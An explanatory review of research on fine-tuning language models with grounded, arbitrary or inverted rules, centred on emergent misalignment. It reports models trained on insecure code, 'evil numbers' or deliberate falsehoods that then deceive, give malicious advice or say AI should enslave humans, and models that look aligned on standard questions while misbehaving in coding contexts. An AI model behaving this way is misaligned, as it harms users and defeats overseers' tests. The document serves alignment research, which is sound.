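# Fine-tuning language models on arbitrary or inverted rules: what the comparison shows about values and rule lookup

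## The question and the logic of the comparison

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, warn people of risks and avoid deception, and the models mostly do so on requests like those in their training. A model may behave this way because it has acquired something that works like a value, which leads it to act appropriately wherever the reason behind the training applies. Or it may have learned only which answer goes with which kind of request, as a clerk can charge from a price list without knowing the reasons for the prices.

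Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards, offers a way to tell values from rule lookup. Researchers can train some copies of a model on rules with an ethical reason behind them, others on rules with no reason, and others on rules that reverse the ethical ones. They can then measure how far what each copy learned generalizes beyond its training examples. If it generalizes equally far with or without a reason, the reason probably did not affect the learning.

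### From pretraining to a refusal

In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. In the process it learns grammar, facts and how many kinds of people speak. A model at this stage continues a question about theft as readily as one about baking. Fine-tuning follows, in two main forms. In fine-tuning by demonstration, developers supply requests with the answers they want and adjust the network to make those answers more probable. In fine-tuning by reward (reinforcement learning), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Some researchers add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the intended behaviour and the reasons for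 it before showing them any demonstrations.

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of how a demonstration is made. A user who is thinking of stealing from a convenience store asks whether morning or night would be better. A model trained only to be helpful replies with advice about customer traffic and security cameras. A model given a constitution (a document stating how a model should behave) then criticises this reply and rewrites it as a refusal, on the grounds that stealing would be illegal and unwise. The original question and the new answer go into the training set as a pair.

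Suppose that after training on a few hundred such pairs, the model declines every shoplifting question its developers try. It may be reacting to words like "steal" and "store". It may be following a rule about shoplifting, or it may care in some functional sense about the people who would bear the loss. Or it may have adopted the role of an upright assistant who does not discuss crime. All of these would produce the same refusals on familiar requests.

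Testing a model on new questions gives only limited evidence of whether it has learned values or just a rule. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to decide by a given ethical framework, with a dataset that extends 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. On unseen scenarios, the models' normalised alignment scores rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism (judging acts by their consequences) and by 0.450 for deontology (judging them by duties), so what they learned clearly generalised beyond the training scenarios. But a consistent rule with no moral content might generalise too, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement depended on the ethical content. This matters in practice because, as Li and colleagues point out, language models acting as agents have blackmailed people and leaked information in test scenarios that differed from their safety training.

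### Three kinds of rule, and what makes one arbitrary

The shoplifting question can illustrate all three kinds of rule. A grounded rule follows from an ethical reason. Under such a rule, the model declines to help anyone take goods from a shop without paying, because the shopkeeper bears the loss. An arbitrary rule has no ethical reason behind it. For example, the model declines to help with any shop whose name begins with B. With an inverted rule, training rewards or demonstrates the opposite of the grounded rule, so the model helps people who want to take goods without paying and turns away people who want to pay.

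For a fair comparison, the training sets should be matched controls, alike in format, length and amount and different only in the feature under test. Each could contain 500 questions about shops, half of them answered with the same polite refusal. Exact matching is difficult, however. If the arbitrary set included questions about theft, a model following the B rule would have to help thieves at every shop whose name doesn't start with B, so the control would include a good deal of inverted training. Theft questions therefore have to be left out of the arbitrary set, which means the two sets differ in topic as well as in rule.

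Developmental psychologists have long studied a similar contrast in children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Elliot Turiel began in the 1970s to compare how children react to one child hitting another and to a child wearing pyjamas to school. Researchers tell a child a short story about a misdeed and ask whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher or the school allowed it, whether it would be wrong in another place or at another time, and why. They classify the judgment as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say, and as conventional if the child thinks its wrongness depends on the authorities and is limited to that setting. Most children in the early studies drew this distinction by age four. They said that hitting was wrong because it harmed the victim, and that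 breaches like chewing gum in class were wrong because of custom, orders, coordination or the threat of punishment.

These questions apply fairly well to models. One can tell a model that its operator has cancelled a rule, move the case to another setting, or ask for the reason. A rule is arbitrary here if its only support is that somebody laid it down. The B rule is therefore more arbitrary than an ordinary convention, which has a use. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, a study of preschool children, describes conventions as rules that coordinate people and signal group membership.

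The philosopher William Frankena distinguished two senses of "moral", one opposed to "non-moral" and the other to "immoral". Arbitrary rules differ from grounded ones in the first sense, because a shop's initial is not a moral matter. Inverted rules differ from grounded ones in the second, because they are still about the shopkeeper's loss but count that loss in the opposite direction. Comparing a grounded rule only with an inverted one would show what happens when a moral lesson changes direction, but not whether a lesson without moral content would have spread just as far.

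The psychological test also has weaknesses that carry over. In *No Fair!*, a study of how children see fairness, 64 per cent of four-year-olds thought a conventional breach would still not be okay if the teacher allowed it, and 70 per cent thought the same of a moral breach. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the question about authority may not be enough on its own to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have never agreed that these features define moral judgment. Two studies that used more serious, adult cases, such as slavery and whipping, also found large departures from the expected pattern, though critics dispute their methods.

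Interviews by Richard Shweder and his colleagues with orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar raised a deeper problem. The participants treated a widow's eating fish as a serious moral wrong, although it seemed to harm nobody. Turiel and his collaborators replied that the participants did see harm in it, because they believed that fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite, that she might then have sex, and that her husband's spirit would suffer for it. If the reply is right, whether a rule counts as arbitrary depends on what the learner believes about its consequences. A language model has been trained on the writings of people with many such beliefs, so a rule about food or dress that looks arbitrary to an experimenter may not be arbitrary to the model, and a rule about the initials of shop names is probably a safer choice.

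Models may not organise moral and other norms as people do, either. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a moral standard, in some other standard (prudence, etiquette, taste, quality of evidence) or in a merely descriptive quality. They showed the pairs to 14 openly available models of up to 14 billion parameters and traced which attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, affected the verdict. The heads that mattered for moral verdicts carried about the same share of the effect for the other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. The models could still name the right standard for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, so they seem to distinguish manners from morals while judging both with much the same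 components. The study tested verdicts on short phrases and involved no fine-tuning, so it bears only indirectly on trained rules. Still, an arbitrary rule that takes the form of etiquette might generalise through the same components as a moral one, which would make it a poor control.

### Four accounts of what training installs

In lookup behaviour, the most modest possibility, the model gives the trained response to recognisable types of request, and the training has no effect on cases that share only the reason for that response. A narrow rule reaches somewhat further. The model applies a general condition, such as "this is about shoplifting", however the user words the request, but only within the domain of the training. A value, as the word is used here, is a disposition that produces fitting behaviour wherever its reason applies, including in untrained domains, but not where the reason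 no longer applies. This definition concerns behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. A persona is the character a model acts as, with traits that tend to shift together. The persona account is based on the persona selection hypothesis, which Del Pinal and colleagues set out to test. According to this hypothesis, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training mostly elicits and refines one of them.

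The table gives the predictions for a model fine-tuned on the grounded shop rule.

| Test | Lookup | Narrow rule | Value | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request (how to "leave with a few things and skip the till") | Declines only while the wording resembles the training | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Same reason, new domain (spending a stranger's forgotten gift-card balance) | No change | No change | Declines | Declines, if the character is a considerate one |
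| Unrelated domains (taste in films, humour, formality) | No change | No change | No change | Traits shift together, perhaps towards the prim and formal |
| The reason lapses (a shop owner asks how a thief would get past her own cameras) | Declines, if the wording is familiar | Declines, if the case falls under the letter of the rule | Helps | Depends on the character: a timid one declines, a sensible one helps |
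| Self-description | Little change | States a policy about shops, if anything | Cites the loss to others, in line with its conduct | Describes a whole character, including traits absent from the training |

Rewording is the most common test and the least informative. The gift-card test separates lookup and narrow rules from values and personas. Breadth is easy to overrate, though, because a model that has started to decline nearly everything or has become generally timid will also pass. The shop owner's question distinguishes both from a model with the value, which would not object, since nobody stands to lose anything. Self-description is the weakest evidence of the five, because a model can write a good paragraph about respect for property from pretraining alone. It is stronger evidence if it changes with the training and agrees with what the model does.

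Values and personas also overlap. A considerate character has considerate values, and a language model might hold values only as part of a persona. A study can still test how specific the character is. Del Pinal and colleagues point out that any reasonable ethical theory recommends declining harmful requests, so better refusals could come from a generic "good assistant" persona. They therefore also asked their models about beliefs on which the theories disagree, such as whether one should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm.

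The arbitrary and inverted copies matter because the accounts also predict different results for them. If training installs lookup, all three copies should give their trained answers and change nowhere else. If it installs values, the grounded copy should improve on the gift card, the inverted copy should get worse, and the arbitrary copy should stay the same, because its rule has no underlying reason to extend to new cases. The persona account allows for wider changes. An inverted rule might evoke a generally malicious character and spread very widely, and even an arbitrary rule could spread if the oddity is typical of some sort of person.

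A model could be of different types on different topics. It might have something like a value about theft but only a rule lookup for questions about medication, and an average over many tests would hide the difference.

### Why examples cannot settle the matter

The comparison rests on a problem about evidence that is older than machine learning. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why observations of green emeralds support the claim that all emeralds are green. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) restates his example. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain time and blue after it. If that time is still in the future, every emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", and the two claims differ only about emeralds observed after that time. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning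 that we may extend them from observed cases to new ones, and said that "grue" is not projectible. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) stresses, his riddle is why people accept some conjectures and dismiss others with the same support, not whether anyone is entitled to predict the future.

Goodman argued that we can't justify preferring "green" by calling it simpler, because simplicity depends on the language. Suppose a community's basic colour words are "grue" and its mirror image, "bleen" (blue before the time, green after it). To say that emeralds are green, its members would have to say that emeralds are grue before January 1, 2030 and bleen afterwards, in the wording of *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes the general point for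 machine learning that the length of a description depends on the encoding, so no hypothesis is simplest under every encoding.

A grue-like version of the shop rule is "decline to help thieves in conversation, and help them when working as an agent with access to tools". If all the demonstrations are conversations, this rule fits every one of them. People find it absurd, but nothing in the training data contradicts it. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of underspecification explains why safety training can fail to carry over to new settings. They illustrate it with preferences for certain cheeses, which are consistent with a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or no wider taste at all.

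Since the examples fit more than one solution, the learner's prior bias determines which one it reaches. In machine learning, an inductive bias is a built-in tendency towards some of the solutions that fit. Part of it comes from the design of the network and the training procedure. In linear models, the standard procedure always ends at a solution with small weights, though many others fit equally well. In a language model, a large part presumably comes from pretraining, which determines what the model can already represent easily and so, loosely, which language its hypotheses are in. Borrowing Goodman's term, Del Pinal and colleagues argue that an ethical outlook will project well to new cases only if the model has a robust and coherent representation of it from pretraining, however good the outlook may be as a theory.

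A value may be simpler than a long list of cases, but that is not enough to show that a network will learn the value. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that classical learning theory proves a link between the simplicity of a whole class of models and reliable generalisation, but they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which of the rules that fit the training data a language model will apply to new cases. It may be a rule that nobody has considered, because image-recognition networks are known to rely on features that people cannot make sense of.

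### Random labels and control tasks

Earlier work shows how a meaningless task can serve as a control. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the training labels in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. With the true labels, a standard network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training pictures and 85.75 per cent on new ones. With random labels, the same network, with the same settings, again reached 100 per cent in training but scored 9.78 per cent on new pictures, about what guessing among ten classes would yield. Training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, a network learned 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels.

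So a network can get every training example right without having learned anything general, and so can a language model that declines every shoplifting question in its training set. Zhang and colleagues also tried putting random labels on only a fraction of the pictures. The networks still fitted every training example, but their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the fraction grew. They were learning the real pattern and memorising the exceptions in the same run, and a fine-tuned language model could well do the same with its rules.

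An arbitrary rule, however, differs from random labels, which follow no pattern that a model could extend to new pictures. The B rule has no ethical reason behind it, but it is perfectly regular, so a model can apply it correctly to shops that were not in its training data. In this respect it resembles the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised for a different problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

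Their subject was probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal states of a language model. A probe with high accuracy might show that the model represents parts of speech, or the probe might simply have memorised which words are nouns. To find out, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it then kept wherever it appeared. They drew the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones. A probe can learn this task only by memorising word after word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

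selectivity = accuracy (real task) − accuracy (control task)

A simple linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with an additional hidden layer scored slightly higher on the real task, at 97.3, but it also scored 92.8 on the random tags, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Judged on the real task alone, the two probes would have seemed equivalent. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two layers of the language model. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate (97.2 against 96.6), but probes on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

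The method is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, presents it in the same form. Critics' objections to it apply almost unchanged to arbitrary rules. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a different kind of task. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. The B rule has the same fault. A model can apply it by looking at one letter, while the theft rule requires it to understand what the user intends. A fairer arbitrary rule would also require some understanding of the request, such as declining whenever the user plans to walk to the shop.

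*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where the subtraction gave a misleading ranking. One type of probe scored 74.48 per cent on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared. Another test in the same study had ranked it as the most selective. The paper's explanation is that randomness does not guarantee that the model's internal states contain nothing useful for the control task. For rules, the corresponding worry is that pretraining has attached meanings to a feature that the experimenter thought was meaningless.

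### The same subtraction for rules

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose researchers fine-tune three copies of a model, one each on the grounded, arbitrary and inverted shop rules, and put 200 requests in each test. The gift-card test measures whether the concern about loss carries over to a new domain. For the matching test of the arbitrary rule, the researchers ask harmless questions about hotels whose names begin with B.

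| Copy (invented figures, per cent) | Follows its own rule on new shop questions | Declines gift-card misuse | Declines questions about B-named hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 40 | 2 |
| Grounded | 96 | 70 | 3 |
| Arbitrary | 95 | 52 | 25 |
| Inverted | 95 | 15 | 2 |

On new shop questions, the grounded copy scores 96 and the arbitrary copy 95, a difference of 1 point. Both copies have learned what they were taught, and the scores in this column are not evidence about their values.

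In the new domain, training raised the refusal rate from 40 to 70 per cent on the gift-card requests, which test the grounded rule, and from 2 to 25 per cent on the hotel questions, which test the arbitrary rule. The final rates differ by 45 points, but the gains of 30 and 23 points differ by only 7. With 200 requests per test, the standard error of that 7-point difference is nearly 6 points, so it would be weak evidence that a rule based on a reason generalizes further than one based on an initial letter.

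The arbitrary copy also became more likely to decline gift-card misuse, going from 40 to 52 per cent, because it had practised refusing, although its training had nothing to do with loss or theft. The content of the grounded copy's lesson therefore accounts for 70 − 52 = 18 points of its 30-point improvement, which is well beyond sampling error. The inverted copy, at 15 per cent, is 37 points below the arbitrary one. Lookup alone would have left all three copies at about 40 per cent.

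Neither subtraction is correct in general. The 7-point difference compares how far each kind of rule generalizes to new cases of its own kind, while the 18-point difference measures what moral content adds on a moral test. The same issue arises in work on probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines models' internal states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning and uses two controls. One gives all the states at a position the same random label, to show what a probe detects beyond the position itself. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, to show whether the probe can tell successful states from failed ones there. In both fields, a selectivity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which control was used.

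No published study appears to have compared grounded, arbitrary and inverted rules in one matched design. Del Pinal and colleagues come close in method, comparing four constitutions with the same starting prompts and equal amounts of data, but a developer might reasonably choose any of the four, and none is arbitrary or inverted. The evidence therefore has to come from partial contrasts between experiments that used different models, amounts of training and tests, so subtractions like the ones above are rarely possible. We can still compare whether a lesson spreads, in which direction, and whether it stops at cases where the reason behind it no longer applies. We start with inverted training because it has produced the most conspicuous spread, the broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad examples that researchers call emergent misalignment.

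## Training on reversed good behaviour

The best-known experiment with an inverted rule uses computer code. An assistant that writes code for a beginner should make it secure, or at least mention its vulnerabilities, because the beginner may use it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to do the opposite. Their training set paired 6,000 requests for simple programs with code that contained a security hole and no warning. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, acted deceptively and gave users malicious advice.

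### Insecure code and its controls

The researchers kept sinister vocabulary out of the training set. They explain in the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version Nature published in January 2026, that they removed all comments, inspected the variable names and searched for security-related words. The word "payload" still appears five times, always inside an ordinary function call. For the main test, they asked the trained model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score each answer for alignment and coherence. They used 48 further questions, fixed in advance, to check that the effect was not limited to those eight.

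In a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans describes the fine-tuned GPT-4o as sometimes aligned and sometimes not. A follow-up study by Chua and colleagues found that the later GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48 per cent of the time after training on insecure code. Rates on the 48 extra questions were lower. A referee for Nature noted rates of about 3 per cent or less for every model except GPT-4o, though GPT-4.1, which the authors added in their reply, gave misaligned answers much more often.

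The result has held up in GPT-4o. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the training and found that misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 13.4 on a set of general alignment questions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models from Alibaba. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

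Betley and colleagues also trained copies of the model on datasets that each differed from the original in one way, or on a different task, because a misalignment rate alone doesn't show which feature of the data caused the misalignment.

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the model learns to answer | Misalignment on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary help with a program | Code with an undisclosed flaw | Yes |
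| Secure code | The same | Sound code | None |
| Class | Insecure code, for a lesson in computer security | The same flawed code | Almost none |
| Compliance | Something harmful | Whatever the user asked for | Almost none |
| "Evil numbers" | More numbers for a series | Numbers with bad associations | Yes, with questions in a similar format |
| Ordinary numbers | More numbers for a series | Numbers without such associations | None |

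The secure-code copy shows that 6,000 programming examples don't corrupt a model by themselves. But the secure and insecure sets differ in both the code and its moral significance, so comparing the two can't show whether the model reacted to bad code or to what bad code implies about whoever supplies it. The class set separates these explanations because its answers contain the same code as the insecure set, and only the user's message is different. Both copies therefore got the same practice in writing vulnerable programs, so that practice can't explain why only one became hostile. The two sets differ in whether the assistant gives users what they want or secretly lets them down.

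Evans suggests that each training step that makes flawed code more probable also makes the assistant slightly more malicious, because a malicious assistant might slip a flaw into a beginner's program and a well-meaning one would hardly ever do so. A model that was malicious only about code would fit the examples just as well, but none of them shows the assistant behaving decently on another topic, so nothing in the training limits the change to code. This is the same problem as with the grue-like rule, and here the model takes the broad reading where its trainers might have expected the narrow one.

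One of the Nature referees thought this interpretation read too much into the class control. The referee suggested that mentioning a class may simply be a strong benign cue that overrides whatever the model would otherwise have generalised. That is possible, and it would make the copy's good behaviour less reassuring. But such a cue can only work if the model connects the purpose of a request with the meaning of the answer, so under either explanation the model is responding to more than the code.

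The more serious worry is that a model can do well on the eight questions and still have changed in ways that appear elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 then looked aligned on the standard questions at every mixture they tried. But when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) set a coding context, misaligned answers returned, and they increased with the share of insecure code in the training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 followed a similar pattern. The good examples seem to have supplied the missing pressure for these models to learn a narrower lesson, which was to be malicious around code. The "almost none" in the table refers only to ordinary questions.

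The amount of training data also affects misalignment. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little of it. Perhaps a model can learn a few hundred examples individually, and changing its general character becomes easier only when there are thousands.

To create the evil numbers dataset in the table, researchers instructed a model to be evil and asked it to continue series of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and trained models on the series alone. The model's answers contained many numbers such as 666 and 911. Models trained on them gave misaligned answers when the test questions followed the format of the training prompts. Training on numbers that GPT-4o produced without instructions, or under a similar but benign instruction, did not have this effect.

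The number 666 harms nobody who receives it, so training on it doesn't give a model an example of disregarding harm. The number is bad only through its associations in religion and popular culture. A model that takes on a sinister character after such training has responded to the kind of speaker who would choose these numbers, which fits the persona account better than the value account. The number series may also contain other traces of the evil role a model was playing when it wrote them. The effect also depends on test prompts matching the format of the training data, which suggests that the model learned something weaker or more conditional than it does from code.

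### Wrong advice, subtle and obvious

Code might have been a special case. In an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested eight kinds of advice: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. In each domain, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and give each a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones included more technical detail. Because the questions and the model writing the answers stay the same, comparing the sets comes close to isolating the effect of whether the answers are right.

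They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 of Betley and colleagues' questions, with a stricter judge that counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Correct advice produced no misalignment in any domain. Every set of wrong advice produced misalignment, to a similar degree across domains and more than insecure code did. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to make a quick buck, and the misaligned model suggests selling counterfeit goods.

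Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical or absurd answers at test time, and answers that the judge classed as incoherent were excluded from the score. Another possible explanation is that a plausible mistake looks more like deception than a ridiculous one does. Crude or alarming wording is unlikely to have caused the damage, since subtle errors did at least as much as obvious ones.

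Fine-tuning by reward gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate answers, and misalignment rose as training went on. This removes one possible explanation of the earlier results, that wrong answers written by another model might have passed on some of that model's style or attitude, because here o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only a score. They infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it from earlier training, and they link the change to internal features that correspond to a "toxic persona".

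### Falsehoods that harm nobody

The mathematics and science sets had about as much effect as the rest, although a wrong answer to a sum rarely hurts people the way bad medical advice can. Harm may therefore not be what connects the training to its consequences. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the crucial factor is training a model to assert what it represents as false.

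The researchers had a model write wrong answers to ordinary questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then asked it three times in a row to make each answer more wrong. Another model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. When a user asks where to go to see the Eiffel Tower, for example, the mildest wrong answer is Madrid, and the worst is that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level and on a control set of correct answers.

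In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 per cent after training on the worst, with little loss of general ability. The team measured belief as the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, before fine-tuning, when choosing between it and the correct one. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed an answer, the more misaligned it became after training on it, with correlations above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions. After training, the models freely stated wrong answers but still gave more probability to the true ones in multiple-choice questions.

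These correlations don't isolate disbelief. More unbelievable answers are also more absurd, and answers about towers in the sea might make a model act like a joker or a crank for other reasons. A second experiment partly addresses this by keeping the falsehood constant. The researchers chose 12 facts about public events that the model clearly treated as true, such as the British vote to leave the European Union, and trained it on the false version in two ways. One set of answers came from a model told to answer incorrectly. The other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the false version was true, for example one where Remain won. The researchers deleted the instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

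Both kinds of training made the model assert the false fact. Training on answers from the coherent account caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and it also left the model with less of its original belief. Among models trained on the instructed writer's answers, misalignment had a correlation of 0.96 with how much of the true belief had survived. The two sets of answers differ enough in wording for a simple word-counting program to tell them apart, so some difference in tone could be contributing. Neither set looks dangerous, and a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false-fact set. That filter and a second one flagged between 76 and 99 per cent of the overtly harmful medical and financial sets.

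If this account is right, the training inverted a rule of honesty, that speakers should say what they take to be true. A false answer about a referendum seems to lead to malicious answers about other things because a dishonest speaker would give both. The account would also explain why subtle medical errors do as much damage as grotesque ones, provided the model recognises both as errors. It does not explain the evil numbers, which aren't assertions.

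### Many models, each with a benign twin

Most of these findings come from a few models and a short list of questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight openly available models on 13 harmful datasets, using the same procedure throughout. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a benign counterpart on the same prompts with good answers. They tested eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans, on 3,202 items, leaving out any item from the same domain as the training.

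Their measure allows for the fact that some bad behaviour is common before any harmful training. If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before the training and *r′* after it, the shift is

Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. If a model initially deceives in 60 per cent of the relevant tests, a shift of 0.425 would raise that to 77 per cent, because it adds 0.425 of the remaining 40 percentage points.

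The benign twins showed almost no shift, which is good evidence that the content of the answers causes the shift, rather than the topic or fine-tuning itself. The harmful sets affected some models far more than others. Averaged over all sets and behaviours, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral's figure probably overstates its misalignment, because the model also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability.

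The null result for Qwen3.8-27B has several possible explanations. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that saves computation by training small add-on matrices instead of the whole network. In this model's unusual architecture, those matrices leave much of the processing untouched. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used LoRA on Qwen3.6-27B and obtained strong misalignment, but with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) five times as high. Qwen3.8-27B might therefore become misaligned under different training settings. Domingues and colleagues also ran each combination only once.

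Training on insecure code had a surprisingly weak effect. Averaged over the eight models, it produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, although discrimination shifted by 0.18. Training on a dataset of wrong mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions, while deception shifted by 0.31. Scores on the eight questions track the overall amount of change fairly well, but models with identical scores often misbehave in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores, the median gap on the behaviour where the two models differed most was 0.28, four times what measurement noise would produce. "Broad" misalignment therefore usually affects some behaviours more than others, and which ones depends on both the training set and the model.

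### Reversing one judgement at a time

Inverted training can target single moral judgements instead of using thousands of bad deeds. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) altered such judgements, for instance so that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They wrote 300 specific cases for each of four ethical outlooks and compared fine-tuning with methods that edit particular associations in a network. The main experiments used GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019.

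The model edited with LoRA gave the new judgement every time on the original wording. On average, it scored 0.86 when the test reworded the action and 0.93 when it reworded the connecting verb (cheating "showcases" or "exemplifies"). ROME, which rewrites one association directly, also succeeded on the original wording and scored 0.79 with a different verb, but only 0.27 with a different description of the action. The ROME result resembles lookup in the sense used here, because the new judgement depends largely on the phrase the edit targeted.

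There is only thin evidence that one can invert a moral verdict without wider effects. Judgements about neighbouring cases hardly moved under any method, but Ripa and Davies measured the absolute change in the probability of particular words, which will be tiny if a word was improbable from the start. They call their test of side effects limited, and they did not ask the sort of open questions that revealed the effects of insecure code. Some of their edits, such as describing wildlife conservation as protecting tourism, change the emphasis more than they invert the verdict. The study does show that a model can learn a reversed verdict and apply it to new wordings, but a narrow rule would explain this just as well as a value would.

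### Lost inhibitions or bad values

Some critics think that inverted training merely undoes developers' work in teaching models to hold back. One of the Nature referees raised this objection about refusal. Arditi and colleagues had already found a single direction in models' internal states that governs refusals on all topics, so it would be unsurprising if a narrow set of bad examples weakened refusal everywhere.

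The compliance control directly tests whether losing the habit of refusal explains the misalignment. This model was trained to accept harmful requests, yet it gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight neutral questions. The insecure-code model gave malicious answers unprompted but still refused most harmful requests. Since each problem can occur largely without the other, a single loss of refusal can't account for both.

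*Knowingly Wrong* supports the same conclusion. It reports compliance with harmful requests for two of its false facts, and the scores stayed close to zero, with no consistent rise in the models trained to assert the falsehood. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, stopped refusing even when trained on the mildest errors, but training on more badly wrong answers still made it more misaligned.

The Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* suggests more broadly that fine-tuning broke the whole layer of control that turns a text predictor into a polite assistant, and that the model fell back on imitating people on the internet. The post's replication of the insecure-code model was chatty. It said it would make kindness mandatory if it ruled the world, played a convincing drunk, and answered a Muslim user with "As a Muslim, I". GPT-4o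 judged 100 answers from each model and rated those from the insecure-code model as far more likely to come from a human.

Training a model on wrong advice does more than uncover misalignment that safety training had hidden. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful queries. If the misalignment had only been hidden, this model should have shown it from the start. It scored 7 per cent on their test, because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and was not generally malicious. Training on wrong advice then made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same training.

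The helpful-only model is still a trained assistant, so the post's explanation, that the model's manners broke down, could apply to it too. Experiments on base models, which have only been pretrained, test this explanation better. In conference slides, Betley and colleagues report training a base model on the same code under two sets of labels. When the labels presented the code as written by an "assistant", 58.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 2.6 per cent after training on secure code. When the labels presented it as written by "User_2", the figures were 5.6 and 1.6 per cent. Subtracting the secure-code control leaves an effect of 55.6 points with the "assistant" label and 4.0 points with the "User_2" label.

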